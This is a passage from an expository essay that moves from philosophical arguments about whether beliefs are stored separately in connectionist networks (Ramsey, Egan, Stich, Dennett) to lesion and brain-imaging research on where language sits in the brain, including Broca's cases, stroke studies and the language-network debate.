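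The four-weight network described earlier shows that one stored input can affect an output while another, stored in the same weights, does not. Its weights, (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0), are a quarter of x₁ = (1, 1, 1, 1) plus a quarter of x₂ = (1, 1, 1, −1). For the new input (1, 0, 0, 1), the output is 0.5. The part of the weights from x₁ contributes 0.5, and the part from x₂ contributes 0.25 − 0.25 = 0. So x₂ does not affect this output, even though storing it changed both of the weights in use.

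That answer is available only because the network adds up the contributions of the patterns it learned. Someone who knows those patterns can split the weights into one part per pattern, but the weights alone don't determine the split, because different sets of patterns can add up to the same total. In Network A, training repeatedly adjusted the weights for all the propositions together, and the hidden units do more than add, so there is no equally obvious way to divide the weights. A convincing counterexample would need representations that share weights and also act separately. If each separately active part served only one proposition, Ramsey and colleagues could reply that the network was not the kind they meant.

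### Does common sense take a view on storage?

Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, finds a gap earlier in the argument. Ramsey and colleagues reason that because no separate part of the network represents a given proposition, its representation causes nothing. This follows only if a cause has to be a separate part, and they never argue for that. Egan compares beliefs to the gene for sickle-cell disease, which has a distinct role in genetics even if the chemical structure behind it has no distinct role in biochemistry. The example is a poor one, since biochemists had long since traced the disease to a single change in the haemoglobin molecule. The general point is still sound, since a traffic jam, for example, can make someone late even though it isn't a part of any car.

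Egan's own view is that everyday psychology commits people to very little. To have a belief, on this view, is to be in an internal state with a certain meaning and certain typical causes and effects, however the brain produces it. By six or seven, children can competently explain other people's actions by their beliefs and desires, but there is no evidence that children have any opinion about how brains store beliefs. Refuting everyday psychology would take a stranger discovery than shared weights, such as that most people are robots that Martians control remotely.

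This is a good reason not to infer from shared weights that there are no beliefs. It helps less with the Clouseau example, because Egan accepts something like propositional modularity, so there still has to be a fact about which belief played a causal role. Egan suggests that the current activations of the hidden units may determine which belief it was, but does not show how to identify it from them.

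Martin Davies, as Egan reports, makes a related argument about concepts. He says that someone who reasons that Oscar is a bachelor and so is unmarried, and reasons the same way about Elmer, uses a single grasp of the concept "bachelor" both times. Davies thinks this requires one internal state that is at work in every such inference. Many distributed networks have no such state. In an example by Paul Smolensky, the patterns for coffee in a cup and coffee in a jar are similar but share no identical "coffee" part. Egan replies that ordinary people credit each other with the ability without having a theory of the mechanism. Someone editing a network might care more about the mechanism, since a change to coffee in a cup may not fully carry over to coffee in a jar.

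By 1991 Stich had given up the final step of the original argument, that if common sense is badly wrong about beliefs, there are none. Ancient astronomers were badly wrong about the planets, but the planets they described existed. Whether beliefs are like planets or like phlogiston, which is usually said not to exist, depends on what makes a word refer to something. If a word refers only to things that fit nearly everything a theory says about them, then even modest mistakes in the theory would mean that beliefs, and much else, don't exist. If it refers to whatever people originally attached it to, then phlogiston may exist and be oxygen. Stich came to think that when a theory is seriously mistaken, people's intuitions no longer settle what its words refer to, so "There are no beliefs" would be neither true nor false. This doesn't answer the factual question of whether human memory has parts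 that correspond to single beliefs and can be active or lost separately.

### A brother in Cleveland

Dennett (1975), in *Brain Writing and Mind Reading*, examines the idea that brains store beliefs as sentences in a neural code. A scientist who could read the code should also be able to write in it. Dennett imagines a surgeon, capable of any rewiring however delicate, who gives Tom, an only child, the belief that he has an older brother living in Cleveland. In a bar, a friend asks whether Tom has any brothers or sisters. Tom mentions the brother in Cleveland, and the friend asks for the brother's name.

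Tom may be baffled, wonder where the idea came from and take it back. In that case the surgeon has produced a sentence and a feeling of conviction that disappears once Tom thinks about it. Or Tom may insist both that he is an only child and that he has an older brother in Cleveland. Dennett doesn't count this as a belief either, because Tom can't connect it with anything else he thinks. In another essay, reprinted in the collection *Brainstorms*, Dennett adds a version in which Tom gives his brother's name as Sam and recounts incidents from their childhood. Now Tom does believe in the brother, but the surgeon has had to install many other beliefs and remove some.

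The surgeon might not have to write all the supporting beliefs. Joan Straumanis suggested to Dennett that Tom could unconsciously make them up, much as an oyster forms a pearl around an irritant. In Big Think's *Why We Can't Think Outside the Belief Box*, Dennett later compared this to Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder in which patients invent answers. Tom might say that the brother is called Alfonso and drives a taxi. One insertion would then be enough to start the process, but Tom would still end up with many new beliefs.

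The argument rests on Dennett's view that a person holds a belief because it fits with the rest of what they believe, and that it lasts only as long as it can survive conflicting evidence. The philosopher Antony Flew had argued that what matters is how a person is disposed to think and act from now on, however the belief got there. Dennett's stories are largely consistent with this, since the Tom who remembers Sam counts as a believer despite the surgery. The disagreement is over how much coherence a belief needs, and Dennett requires a lot. He remembers from a Chekhov play that Balzac was married in Berditchev, and would give that answer for a thousand dollars, but he does not count it among his beliefs.

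The belief that one has a brother is also unusually hard to insert, because it contradicts all of one's childhood memories. Suppose the surgeon instead made Henry believe that the car keys are in the refrigerator. Henry would look there. He couldn't say how he knew, but people often forget where they learned something. He would also have to believe that the keys are not in his pocket, so even this belief would bring others with it, though far fewer than Tom's.

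### Beliefs that nobody stored

Another reason Dennett doubts that each belief has its own place in the brain is that people have too many beliefs. Most people believe that salt is not sugar, that New York is not on the moon, that a grain of salt is smaller than an elephant, and so on without end. The computer scientist Marvin Minsky estimated that a machine would need about a hundred thousand elements of knowledge to behave sensibly in ordinary situations. To store only that many, a brain would have to keep a core set of beliefs and derive the rest when needed.

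The mechanism that derives other beliefs from the core beliefs also needs information about which core beliefs are relevant and what follows from them. If it stores that information as more sentences, it needs another mechanism to use those sentences, and so on without end. Dennett concludes that a brain must store at least some of its information in a form other than sentences.

There may be no stored item to find for a derived belief. For example, Network A's training included "Dogs have legs" but not "Cats have legs", yet the network correctly accepted the second proposition when Ramsey and colleagues tested it. An editor who wanted to remove that belief would have to change whatever the network derives it from.

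### Dependence of content and sharing of storage

If Tom's brain kept each belief on a separate card, the surgeon could add one about the brother without touching the others. But the new card would still contradict the one that records Tom as an only child, and no card would give the brother's name. Beliefs depend on one another for their content, whatever form they take in the brain. Losing one can therefore remove others. Egan points out that if Henry forgets that he has unplugged the phone, he also stops believing that nobody can reach him on it.

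Storing items in the same weights can cause trouble even when the items are independent. Suppose a network stores the telephone numbers of a hundred strangers in the same weights. No number is evidence about any other, yet changing one may corrupt several. Haybron (2000), in *The causal and explanatory role of information stored in connectionist networks*, argues that any problem with explaining a network's behaviour by single stored items arises because many items share the same weights, not because each item is spread across many weights.

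Editing one belief should also change some of the beliefs whose content depends on it, or the believer becomes incoherent, but it should leave alone beliefs that merely share its storage. Storing each belief separately would protect the beliefs that should stay the same, but it would not update the ones that should change. Shared weights sometimes help with those updates, as when learning about chimpanzees also changes what a network expects of gorillas. But these changes depend on how similar the patterns are, not on how the beliefs are logically related. If a network learns that Tom has a brother, it should stop believing that he is an only child, but no overlap between the two patterns guarantees that it will.

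## What brain damage shows about language

Dennett's surgeon is imaginary, but strokes, tumours and real operations do destroy parts of people's brains. Doctors have used the effects of such damage for more than 160 years to work out where language is in the brain. If damage to one part takes away an ability, the ability presumably depended on that part. In adults, aphasia (a loss of language through brain damage) follows damage to the left side of the brain much more often than damage to the right, so language cannot be spread evenly over the whole brain. It has been harder to find out where on the left side it is.

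### Broca's two patients

In 1839 a 30-year-old Frenchman named Leborgne suddenly lost the ability to speak. He entered the Bicêtre hospital and, according to *From Phineas Gage and Monsieur Leborgne to H.M*, stayed for 21 years. He could gesture and vary his tone of voice, but he answered every question with "tan, tan". In 1861 he came under the care of the surgeon Paul Broca, who had just attended a meeting about whether speech depends on the frontal lobes. When Leborgne died days later, Broca found damage on the surface of his left frontal lobe.

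A few months later Broca saw Lelong, an 84-year-old who could say only five words since a stroke the year before: "oui", "non", "toujours", "tois" (for "trois", three, which he used for every number) and "Lelo", for his own name. His brain had damage in roughly the same place. Broca concluded that a fold low on the side of the frontal lobe was apparently essential for articulate speech, and by 1865 he had noticed that most such patients had damage on the left. The rear part of that fold is now called Broca's area. People with Broca's aphasia speak haltingly and struggle to find words and build sentences, but understand others relatively well.

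Later in the century, Karl Wernicke described patients with roughly the opposite problem. They spoke fluently but made little sense and understood little of what they heard. Their damage was in the upper part of the left temporal lobe, in the region now called Wernicke's area. The contrast looked like a double dissociation, and it led to what *Primary Progressive Aphasia Treatment* calls the classical picture, in which the frontal lobe produces language and the temporal lobe decodes it. Norman Geschwind later extended this picture to include white matter, the bundles of long nerve fibres that connect distant areas.

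### The preserved brains

Broca preserved the two brains in alcohol for a museum without cutting them open, so he knew little about any damage below the surface. In *Paul Broca's historic cases*, Dronkers, Plaisant and colleagues (2007) scanned both brains with MRI.

Leborgne's damage went very deep, destroying the insula, an area of cortex hidden beneath the frontal and temporal lobes, along with much else. In places his left hemisphere was only half as wide as the right, which was intact. Within the fold that contains what is now called Broca's area, the worst damage was further forward than that area. Lelong's stroke had damaged only the rearmost part of the modern Broca's area, though dementia had shrunk his whole brain.

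Both men also had damage to a long bundle of fibres, which includes the arcuate fasciculus and connects the frontal lobe with language areas further back. Leborgne's bundle was gone, and Lelong's had small but distinct injuries. Because both men had damage to the fold as well, their cases cannot show which injury took away their speech. *Broca's aphasiacs* (2009) treats the scans as a partial vindication of Broca, and both men's injuries do include the general region he named. Dronkers and colleagues suspected that the fibres mattered too, because people with injuries confined to Broca's area are usually mute or hard to understand for only a few weeks.

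### Separating Broca's area from the fibres beneath it

Strokes make it hard to tell these possibilities apart. Most happen when an artery is blocked, and all the tissue it feeds loses its blood supply at once. A blockage near the start of the branch that feeds Broca's area also cuts off blood to the areas next to it. If Broca's area and the fibres beneath it usually die together, patients with damage to Broca's area will speak badly even if only the fibres matter for speech.

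In *Damage to Broca's area does not contribute to long-term speech production outcome*, Gajardo-Vidal, Lorca-Puls and colleagues (2021) addressed this problem by studying 134 people whose brain damage varied. All had had a stroke in the left frontal lobe between three months and ten years earlier, and their speech areas further back were intact. The researchers used brain scans to calculate how much of each of nine regions every patient had lost, including the two parts of Broca's area (areas 44 and 45) and the front part of the arcuate fasciculus.

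To measure speech, a tester showed each patient a picture of a complex scene and asked for a one-minute description. The score was the number of correct, informative words minus the number of wrong ones, plus marks for grammar, speed and varied sentence structure. The researchers converted this score to a scale on which 60 or below counts as impaired. Patients could also do badly because they had trouble recognising what was in the picture, so the main analysis adjusted for results on a silent test in which they matched related pictures, such as a monkey and a banana. It also adjusted for age, time since the stroke and the total size of the injury.

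When the researchers compared only the two parts of Broca's area, patients with more damage to area 44 spoke worse. Once they included the other regions, only damage to the front part of the arcuate fasciculus predicted worse speech. Damage to these fibres accounted for 79 per cent of the apparent effect of damage to area 44 and 97 per cent of that of damage to area 45. A further analysis weighed the evidence for and against an effect of area 44, and favoured no effect by more than eight to one.

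The researchers also compared three small groups of patients with injuries of similar total size. In this table, a region counts as "damaged" if the patient had lost more than 20 per cent of it.

| Damaged | Largely spared | Patients | Average speech score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area 44 | Front of arcuate fasciculus | 7 | 62.9 |
| Front of arcuate fasciculus | Area 44 | 7 | 55.4 |
| Both | Neither | 8 | 55.5 |

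Patients with damage to both Broca's area and the fibres did no worse than those with damage to the fibres alone, and patients with damage to Broca's area alone scored in the normal range on average. This suggests that the fibres do more than connect Broca's area to the rest of the brain. If that were their only role, destroying Broca's area should be at least as harmful as cutting them.

These groups are tiny, and every patient with damage to Broca's area also had some damage nearby. Measuring the percentage of Broca's area lost could also miss an effect if only one small part of it matters. It is also uncertain which fibres are responsible, because the front part of the arcuate fasciculus runs so close to a longer part that strokes nearly always damage both. The evidence against Broca's area as the cause of lasting speech problems is therefore stronger than the evidence for any specific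 alternative.

Gajardo-Vidal and colleagues suggest that white matter acts as a bottleneck. Fibres from several networks pass through the same small space, so one injury can disrupt all of them and leave little to support recovery. In a patient, this damage can look just like the loss of a speech centre, even though the fibres only carry signals between the areas that produce speech.

### The neurosurgeons' letters

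Surgeons who remove brain tumours often keep the patient awake and apply a weak current to the cortex to find where it interrupts speech. Mandonnet and Duffau (2021), one of two groups of neurosurgeons who wrote to the journal, argued in *Broca's area* that Broca had "wrongly concluded" where the essential centre for speech was. They said that medical schools still teach the mistake and that neurologists had neglected the evidence from surgery. In 2007, for instance, Duffau and two colleagues had reported that patients had only temporary speech problems after surgeons removed tumours together with Broca's area.

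The other letter, by a group under Zehao Zhao, reported that stimulation in 18 patients stopped speech most consistently at the front end of the same part of the arcuate fasciculus. The group concluded that this was the speech production area. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2023) later placed it in the precentral gyrus, a strip of cortex just behind Broca's area, in *Convergence of the arcuate fasciculus and third branch of the superior longitudinal*.

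Lorca-Puls, Gajardo-Vidal and colleagues (2021), in *Reply*, welcomed the agreement but thought both letters went too far. If patients recover after losing Broca's area, damage there is not sufficient to cause lasting problems, but it could still contribute when neighbouring areas are damaged too. Many researchers had believed this since the 1970s, and the study of 134 patients was designed to test it. Tumours also grow slowly, so other areas may have taken over before the operation. Electrical current applied at one point can spread along fibres to distant places. They also rejected the idea of a speech production area, writing that "no such area exists", because speech comes from several areas working together.

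That last conclusion is stronger than their evidence. Fibres matter only because they connect areas, so speech must depend on more than one area. But one of those areas could still do something no other can, and the middle of the precentral gyrus may be such an area. UCSF (2025), the medical university in San Francisco, reports that surgery near there left people with trouble coordinating the movements of speech, while similar surgery in Broca's area did not. *A Neurosurgical Functional Dissection of the Middle Precentral Gyrus during Speech Production* proposes that this area puts syllables in order, a role textbooks traditionally assign to Broca's area.

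### Never needed, or replaced?

Someone who speaks well years after losing Broca's area may never have needed it for ordinary speech, or other areas may have taken over its role. The temporary muteness after fresh injuries suggests that the brain has to replace some lost function. Gajardo-Vidal and colleagues cite a study in which poor blood supply to Broca's area was associated with speech problems in the first 48 hours but not after six months, though that study did not account for damage to neighbouring areas. In other work, stimulating Broca's area disrupted awake patients' performance on tests of the sounds and meanings of words but rarely stopped them from speaking, which suggests that everyday speech may not need it much. To settle this, researchers would have to test the same patients within days of a stroke and again months later, and track damage to the fibres.

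If other areas do take over, this differs from self-repair in language models, where another component makes up for a disabled one immediately. A stroke patient has weeks or months to relearn, so recovery doesn't show that the brain already had a backup for the ability when the stroke happened.

Recovery can also mislead researchers about where the brain processed language before the damage. *Beyond Broca's and Wernicke's* (Lawrence, Carvajal and Ormsby, 2023) describes a 27-year-old who was scanned a year after surgeons had removed a tumour from the left frontal and temporal lobes. During word tasks, the right-hand counterpart of Broca's area was active. Someone who didn't know the patient's history might conclude that this person had always produced words on the right. The apparent shift from left to right may also be partly a scanning error, because tumours can disturb the blood-flow signal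 that such scans measure and make the damaged side look less active than it is.

### The damage behind lasting aphasia

In *The neuroanatomy of Broca's aphasia*, Pracar, Biondo and colleagues (2025) compared 39 people who still had Broca's aphasia at least six months after a left-hemisphere stroke with 41 people whose aphasia had cleared up. They mapped every spot that was damaged in at least 80 per cent of the aphasic group. These spots filled 96 per cent of one part of the insula, but no more than 3.5 per cent of any part of Broca's area.

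The insula lies in the middle of the territory that one large artery supplies, so strokes might often damage it even if it has nothing to do with aphasia. To allow for this, the researchers took the share of aphasic patients with damage at each spot, subtracted the share of recovered patients with damage there, and kept only spots where the difference was at least 55 percentage points. Most of the insula remained on the map, as did areas in the parietal and temporal lobes and several fibre tracts, including the arcuate fasciculus. The remaining spots covered 23 per cent of one part of area 44 and less than 5 per cent of the rest of Broca's area.

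The first map would not show a spot that 75 per cent of the aphasic patients had lost. Many of the patients may therefore have had damage to Broca's area, although the maps show that it was less consistent than damage to the insula. The two groups' injuries also differed in size, and the researchers estimated the damage to fibres from an atlas of healthy brains.

*Revisiting a 150-year-old conundrum on the role of Broca's area* (Ivanova, Riès and Llorens, 2025) describes a large study by Herron and colleagues, who found no link between damage to Broca's area and any of the speech or language abilities they examined, including fluency and the understanding of grammar. Pracar and colleagues cite a study in which 19 of 289 surgical patients developed Broca's aphasia, which was associated with damage to areas further back. Injuries confined to Broca's area are very rare. According to *Why Broca's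 Area Damage Does Not Result in Classical Broca's Aphasia* (Ardila, Bernal and Rosselli, 2016), they cause only mild problems, such as short sentences, some grammatical errors and occasionally what sounds like a foreign accent. Not all clinicians have accepted this, and *Consensus recommendations for clinical functional MRI applied to language mapping* still lists "Broca's aphasia" as a predicted consequence of damage to area 44.

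Lawrence and colleagues note that researchers disagree about the borders of Wernicke's area, probably because the injuries that cause Wernicke's aphasia vary so much in location. Damage to the area is associated with severe aphasia. Surgeons long regarded the area as inoperable, but some have successfully removed tumours from it after mapping language while the patient was awake.

All these findings concern language as a general ability. The 134 stroke patients had injuries averaging about 25 cubic centimetres, or five teaspoons, far too large to show how a brain represents a single word such as "Paris".

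### Born without a left temporal lobe

A woman known in publications as EG learned at 25, from a scan during treatment for depression, that she had no left temporal lobe. She had probably lost it to a stroke before or around birth. Several health professionals told her she should not have more than a fifth-grade vocabulary, but she has a graduate degree and learned Russian well enough to dream in it. Tuckute, Paunov and colleagues (2022), in *Frontal language areas do not emerge in the absence of temporal language*, found that she scored in the 98th percentile on a test of verbal ability. She scored 97.6 on a standard test for aphasia, on which a score below 93.8 would suggest a problem.

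The researchers scanned EG while she read sentences and lists of made-up words. The areas that responded more to the sentences formed a network in her right hemisphere, much like the one that most people have in the left. Her left frontal lobe, which includes the usual site of Broca's area, was intact, but it showed no response to language in two sessions three years apart. It did respond to difficult arithmetic, so the tissue was working. Tuckute and colleagues conclude that frontal language areas develop only if there are temporal language areas to set them up, though one person is weak evidence for a general rule.

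*The cerebellum specializes for language even in the absence of contralateral neocortical* (Wang, Tuckute and colleagues, 2026) describes a more extreme case, a girl born without a left cerebral hemisphere. At 14 she used her right hemisphere for language and had no impairment. Some children have also developed language on the right after surgeons removed the whole left hemisphere. *The language network as a natural kind within the broader landscape* notes that some healthy people also have their language areas on the right, or equally on both sides, and speak just as well.

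Language can also be in an unusual place within the left hemisphere. *Determination of language areas in patients with epilepsy using the super-selective Wada* describes a 29-year-old man whose seizures seemed to start near the usual site of Wernicke's area, in a part of the brain with abnormally formed folds. Before operating, doctors injected an anaesthetic into individual arteries to briefly switch off the areas each one supplied. Injecting the two branches that supplied the suspect area did not affect his language, but he lost nearly all of it when they injected a branch further forward.

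EG's language was in a particular set of areas, roughly the mirror image of the usual ones, and a stroke there would presumably have given her aphasia. The other people's language had not spread throughout their remaining brain tissue either.

### The same injury in an adult

Leborgne's right hemisphere was intact too. EG and the girl without a left hemisphere show that a right hemisphere can support normal language, yet his did not restore his speech in 21 years. His worsening illness may have made recovery harder. But the 39 patients with lasting Broca's aphasia had each suffered only a single left-hemisphere stroke, and at least six months later their undamaged right hemispheres had not made up for the damage.

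The main difference is the age when the damage happened. A baby's right hemisphere can learn language from the start, but an adult's can usually take over only part of it, after decades in which the left hemisphere handled most language. If language were stored everywhere in the adult brain, as the psychologist Karl Lashley came to think memories were in rats, only the amount of damage would matter, not its location. Gajardo-Vidal's matched groups are evidence against this, because their injuries were the same size but had different effects.

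The cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that also responds to language, is an exception to the pattern that early damage is easier to overcome. Wang and colleagues point out that children who injure it early tend to have more severe and longer-lasting language problems than people who injure it later.

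## What brain imaging and recording show about language

Strokes rarely destroy one area of the brain and spare its neighbours, which makes it hard to tell what each area does. Brain scans avoid this problem because researchers can study healthy people and compare thousands of places at once. The usual method, functional MRI (fMRI), measures the changes in blood flow that follow neurons' activity. It divides the brain into voxels, cubes two or three millimetres across that each hold hundreds of thousands of neurons. On its own, fMRI can show that a place responds selectively to language, but not that language depends on it.

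Researchers who use fMRI disagree about how much of the brain responds to language. One group finds a small set of areas that respond to language and almost nothing else. Another finds responses to language all over the brain, and thinks the small set is a product of the first group's methods.

### Sentences against nonsense

Fedorenko, Ivanova and Regev (2024), in *The language network as a natural kind*, argue that language depends on a small set of areas, which they call the language network. They find it with a short test called a localizer, in which a volunteer in the scanner reads sentences such as "nobody could have predicted the earthquake" and strings of non-words such as "u bizby acworrily mape las pome". Both involve recognising letters, but only the sentences have meaning and grammar. The researchers subtract the response to the non-words from the response to the sentences and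 look for voxels where a large difference remains.

The test is easy for volunteers. In the version that Wolna, Wright and colleagues used in *The Extended Language Network* (2026), words appear one at a time for just under half a second each, and the volunteer presses a button whenever a drawing of a hand appears. Two six-minute runs are enough. Comparing clear speech with muffled or backwards speech picks out nearly the same areas. *The language network responds robustly to sentences across tasks* reports that each person's areas also stay in much the same place across six versions of the task.

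The position of the brain's language areas varies from person to person, so Fedorenko and colleagues analyse each brain separately. Suppose one patch of a person's frontal lobe responds to language and the patch beside it responds to any difficult task, but both patches lie a centimetre further back in someone else. In an average of the two brains, one spot may seem to respond to both language and difficulty, although neither person has such a spot. Fedorenko and colleagues blame this blurring for much of the earlier confusion about whether language uses the same brain areas as other kinds of thought.

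They therefore pick out each person's most responsive voxels within a broad zone, then measure how those voxels respond to other things. They measure the response to sentences using different scans from the ones they used to pick the voxels. Otherwise, a voxel that scored highly by chance would get into the network and then count as evidence for it.

In most people this procedure finds five main areas, three in the left frontal lobe and two in the left temporal lobe. They respond to speech, writing and sign language, and also when the person speaks or types, contrary to the classical view that the frontal lobe produces language and the temporal lobe understands it. They respond at least twice as strongly to language as to anything else tested, including music, arithmetic, faces and reasoning about other people's thoughts. Consistent with this, people with damage mainly in these areas lose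 language but can often still do arithmetic and solve logic problems.

### What the network leaves out

Fedorenko and colleagues place much of what people think of as language outside the language network. Anyone can hear, read and repeat the non-word "blork" without knowing what it means. The areas that process speech sounds and letters respond about as strongly to non-words as to real sentences, so Fedorenko and colleagues class these areas as perceptual. They also exclude Broca's area, which they define by its responses rather than its position and believe plans the movements of speech. The stroke studies give some reason to doubt this role, at least as an explanation of lasting speech problems.

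They also exclude three networks that people use for thinking. One responds to demanding tasks, and responds similarly to "Subtract three from six hundred and one, then add two" and "601 – 3 + 2". Another responds to what people believe or want, whether the information comes from text or film. The third, the default mode network, is most active when a person has no task, and can track a story over several minutes. The language network responds as strongly to a list of unrelated sentences as to a connected passage, so it apparently does not process how sentences fit together.

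In an interview quoted by the McGovern Institute (2025), Fedorenko called the language network "basically a glorified parser" and said that thinking happens outside it. *What Does It Mean to Understand Language?* (Casto, Fedorenko and colleagues, 2025) argues that understanding a text also means building a rich mental model of the situation it describes. So these areas specialise in language, but a person needs other brain areas to understand what a sentence is about.

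### The case for the whole brain

Drijvers, Small and Skipper (2025), in *Language is widely distributed throughout the brain*, reject even the narrower claim. They call the localizer circular because researchers use it to define the network by its response to language, then test the same areas for selectivity. They also object that reading isolated sentences in a scanner is unlike ordinary conversation, which involves gestures, faces and a social setting. If the network were self-contained, they argue, it should be able to understand text even if someone cut it out and kept it alive in a vat, which they find implausible. Fedorenko and colleagues could agree, since on their account the network would then be cut off from everything it needs to make sense of what it had parsed.

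Their more serious objection is that averaging can hide brain areas that respond only to particular words. Suppose researchers scan someone who hears ten words. One area responds to every word with a strength of 1. Ten other areas respond just as strongly, but each to a different word. Averaged over all the words, the first area scores 1 and each of the others scores 0.1. A statistical threshold then removes those ten from the map.

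In *The entire brain, more or less, is at work*, Aliko, Franch and colleagues tested whether the language network is what remains after such averaging. They propose that its areas are hubs, places with unusually many connections, that coordinate a changing set of regions elsewhere. They first combined 85 analyses of earlier brain-imaging studies of speech, grammar, word meaning and other topics, and found the familiar frontal and temporal areas. But when they compared studies of verbs with studies of nouns, verbs involved regions associated with movement and nouns involved regions associated with recognising objects.

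They then analysed scans of 86 people watching films. Words in general activated about 5 per cent of the brain. They also had ratings of how strongly each word's meaning relates to 11 kinds of experience, such as taste, vision or leg movement. When they compared each kind with every other, they found differences in 67 per cent of the brain outside the word areas. The word areas acted together as a hub only about a fifth of the time, and at those moments 44 per cent of their connections were with the outlying regions. The main results held up in scans of 49 people listening to an audiobook, which suggests that the pictures in the films did not cause them.

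The 67 per cent figure combines 55 comparisons, each of which covered only about 4 per cent of the brain on average, roughly as much as words in general did. Aliko and colleagues also combined people's maps voxel by voxel, which can blur neighbouring areas together. A region that responds more to "kick" than to "lemon" may be responding to the idea of kicking, and might respond just as much to a film of someone kicking a ball.

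Aliko and colleagues answer that film dialogue leaves no time to imagine each word, and that other studies have found such responses within 50 to 150 milliseconds of the start of a word. They also found that vectors for the dialogue from GPT-2, an early language model, predicted the changing connections between the word areas and the rest of the brain two to four times as accurately as they predicted activity in either. This is evidence that the outlying regions do more than react afterwards. It doesn't show that they deal specifically with language, because a fast, automatic response could still be a response to the thing a word stands for.

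Recordings from inside the brain also showed word information outside the usual language areas. Ten people with epilepsy listened to stories while electrodes in their brains recorded activity. Aliko and colleagues could tell nouns from other words, and verbs from other words, using signals from both inside and outside the language areas. Signals from the language areas were more informative, and 43 per cent of sites there distinguished both kinds of word, compared with 28 per cent elsewhere.

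The hub theory could explain aphasia, since losing a hub would disrupt every region it coordinates. But Drijvers and colleagues also say that these hubs are not limited to language, so damage to them should impair other abilities too. Some patients lose language but keep arithmetic and logic, which is evidence against this part of the theory.

### Is the definition circular?

The charge of circularity is partly right. The localizer selects areas that respond more to sentences than to non-words, so researchers who reported that difference from the same scans would learn nothing new. But the localizer doesn't guarantee that those areas will be unresponsive to music or arithmetic. Fedorenko and colleagues had to test that separately, and they could have found a response.

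The localizer reveals much less about areas outside the network, because it cannot find an area that matters for language but responds equally to sentences and non-words. Fernandino, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Precision fMRI reveals how different cortical networks contribute to lexical semantics*, suspect that it misses the default mode network for this reason. People's minds probably wander when they read non-words, which activates that network. Subtracting the response to non-words could then hide the network's response to sentences.

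Fedorenko, Ivanova and Regev published a reply in 2025, and Fedorenko (2025) set out its main points in a series of posts. They agree that many parts of the brain respond to language, and note that much of their original article was about those parts. They also say that single voxels in the network respond strongly to sentence after sentence, and give an example of one that did so across 500 sentences. An area that only seemed active because researchers had averaged over many different sentences would not do this. This is evidence against the claim that the network is an artefact, but it has no bearing on areas elsewhere that respond to only a few words.

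The two sides also disagree about the size of the areas. Drijvers and colleagues objected to averaging over tens of thousands of voxels, and Fedorenko replied that each area has only tens. In the 2026 study by Wolna and colleagues, from Fedorenko's group, each of the five main areas had between about 150 and 660 voxels. These counts are closer to Fedorenko's figure but still well above it.

### Finding the network without language

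A stronger answer to the charge of circularity is to find the network without using language at all. Stanford University's *Brain scans reveal language-specific brain networks* describes how Cory Shain and Fedorenko attempted this in 2026 with 1,957 scanning sessions from 1,199 people. They grouped parts of the brain whose activity rose and fell at the same time, ignoring what people were doing in the scanner. In individual brains, one of the resulting networks lay in the usual frontal and temporal areas and responded strongly to language and little else. They found a very similar network when they repeated the analysis without any data from language tasks, using only tasks such as remembering the positions of squares on a grid.

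*A language network in the individualized functional connectomes*, an earlier version of the study, also reports that the network differed less between two sessions with the same person than between people, which would be surprising if the network were only an artefact of averaging.

The match with the localizer was far from perfect. In the journal's published *Peer Review File*, a reviewer questioned whether a correlation of about 0.35 between the two kinds of map was high enough. Shain and Fedorenko replied that even two standard maps of the language network correlate at only 0.37, partly because a small shift in position sharply lowers the correlation. The match was weaker still when they left out the language tasks, but they could not tell whether this was due to the missing tasks or to having less data.

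The study answers the objections that the network exists only because the localizer defines it, or because averaging over different people or sentences creates it. It doesn't refute the hub theory, because activity in a set of hubs could also rise and fall together. Nor does it show that the rest of the brain has no part in language. People may talk to themselves silently while doing other tasks, so removing the language tasks may not have removed all the language.

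Wolna and colleagues searched the scans of 772 people for language areas, using a looser threshold, and found 17 candidates beyond the main areas and their right-hemisphere counterparts. Twelve responded to both written and spoken language, and ten of these responded more to language than to a hard memory task, the only other task in the comparison. They include areas in the cerebellum and along the midline of the frontal lobes. A further search deep in the brain added parts of the hippocampus and the amygdala.

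Fedorenko told Trafton, in *The brain's language network is more extensive than previously thought*, that she had noticed such areas early in her career, but that other researchers had urged her to leave them out of her papers. So the older maps were neat partly because of what researchers chose to report. Even so, the strongly responding tissue in all the selective areas of the cortex and cerebellum totalled about 22 cubic centimetres, or 3.5 per cent of the brain's grey matter. That estimate counts only voxels that respond significantly more to sentences than to non-words, so it would miss the brief, word-specific responses that Aliko and colleagues have in mind.

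Both sides think that language depends on more than one brain area. Drijvers and colleagues think it involves the whole brain, while Fedorenko and colleagues think it depends on several areas that work together, of which the one towards the back of the temporal lobe may be the hardest to replace. Most of the remaining disagreement is about whether to count the regions that represent what words are about as part of language.

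### Grammar and meaning in the same tissue

Fedorenko and colleagues report that every area of the network responds to both word meaning and grammar, although researchers have looked for a separate area for each. They found that each area responds more strongly to lists of real words than to lists of non-words, which shows sensitivity to word meaning. Each area also responds more strongly to sentences made of non-words, such as "The flumpy blork was clooding in the meaves", than to lists of non-words, which shows sensitivity to grammar. Shain, Kean and colleagues reached the same conclusion from detailed scans of individuals in *Distributed Sensitivity to Syntax and Semantics throughout the Language Network*.

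The areas even tend to respond most strongly to the same sentences. Across 1,000 sentences, the average correlation between the responses of two areas was 0.67. Electrode recordings show finer differences. Some groups of neurons respond to single words and others to runs of several words, but these groups are mixed together throughout the network. This is close to what Hinton and colleagues expected in 1986, when they proposed that different modules do different jobs and that patterns overlap within each module. A surgeon who removed one of these areas could not expect to remove grammar and leave vocabulary intact.

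Word meanings extend well beyond the network. In 2016 Alexander Huth and colleagues scanned seven people as they listened to more than two hours of stories from a radio programme, and worked out which kinds of words raised activity in each voxel. Voxels that responded most to particular kinds of words, such as those about people, places or numbers, covered much of the cortex in both hemispheres, and their arrangement was broadly similar across listeners. The same word could appear in several regions. "Top", for instance, was grouped with clothing words in one region and with building words in another.

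Fernandino and colleagues tested meaning differently, by checking whether words with similar meanings produced similar patterns of activity. Across three experiments with a total of 105 volunteers, they found this similarity in eight networks. The effect was strongest in parts of the default mode network, and the language network ranked fourth. Activity in the language network was more closely related to features of spelling and sound, so they suggested that this network might not deal mainly with meaning. But the volunteers read single nouns, and the language network responds most strongly to whole sentences, so the experiments may have underestimated its role in meaning.

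Fedorenko accepts that many brain areas are sensitive to meaning, but she thinks those in the language network respond only when the meaning is expressed in words. If she is right, someone who lost the network would lose the word "Paris" but might still recognise a picture of the Eiffel Tower and know which city it is in. People with severe aphasia provide some support for this, since they can judge the meanings of pictures as well as anyone else.

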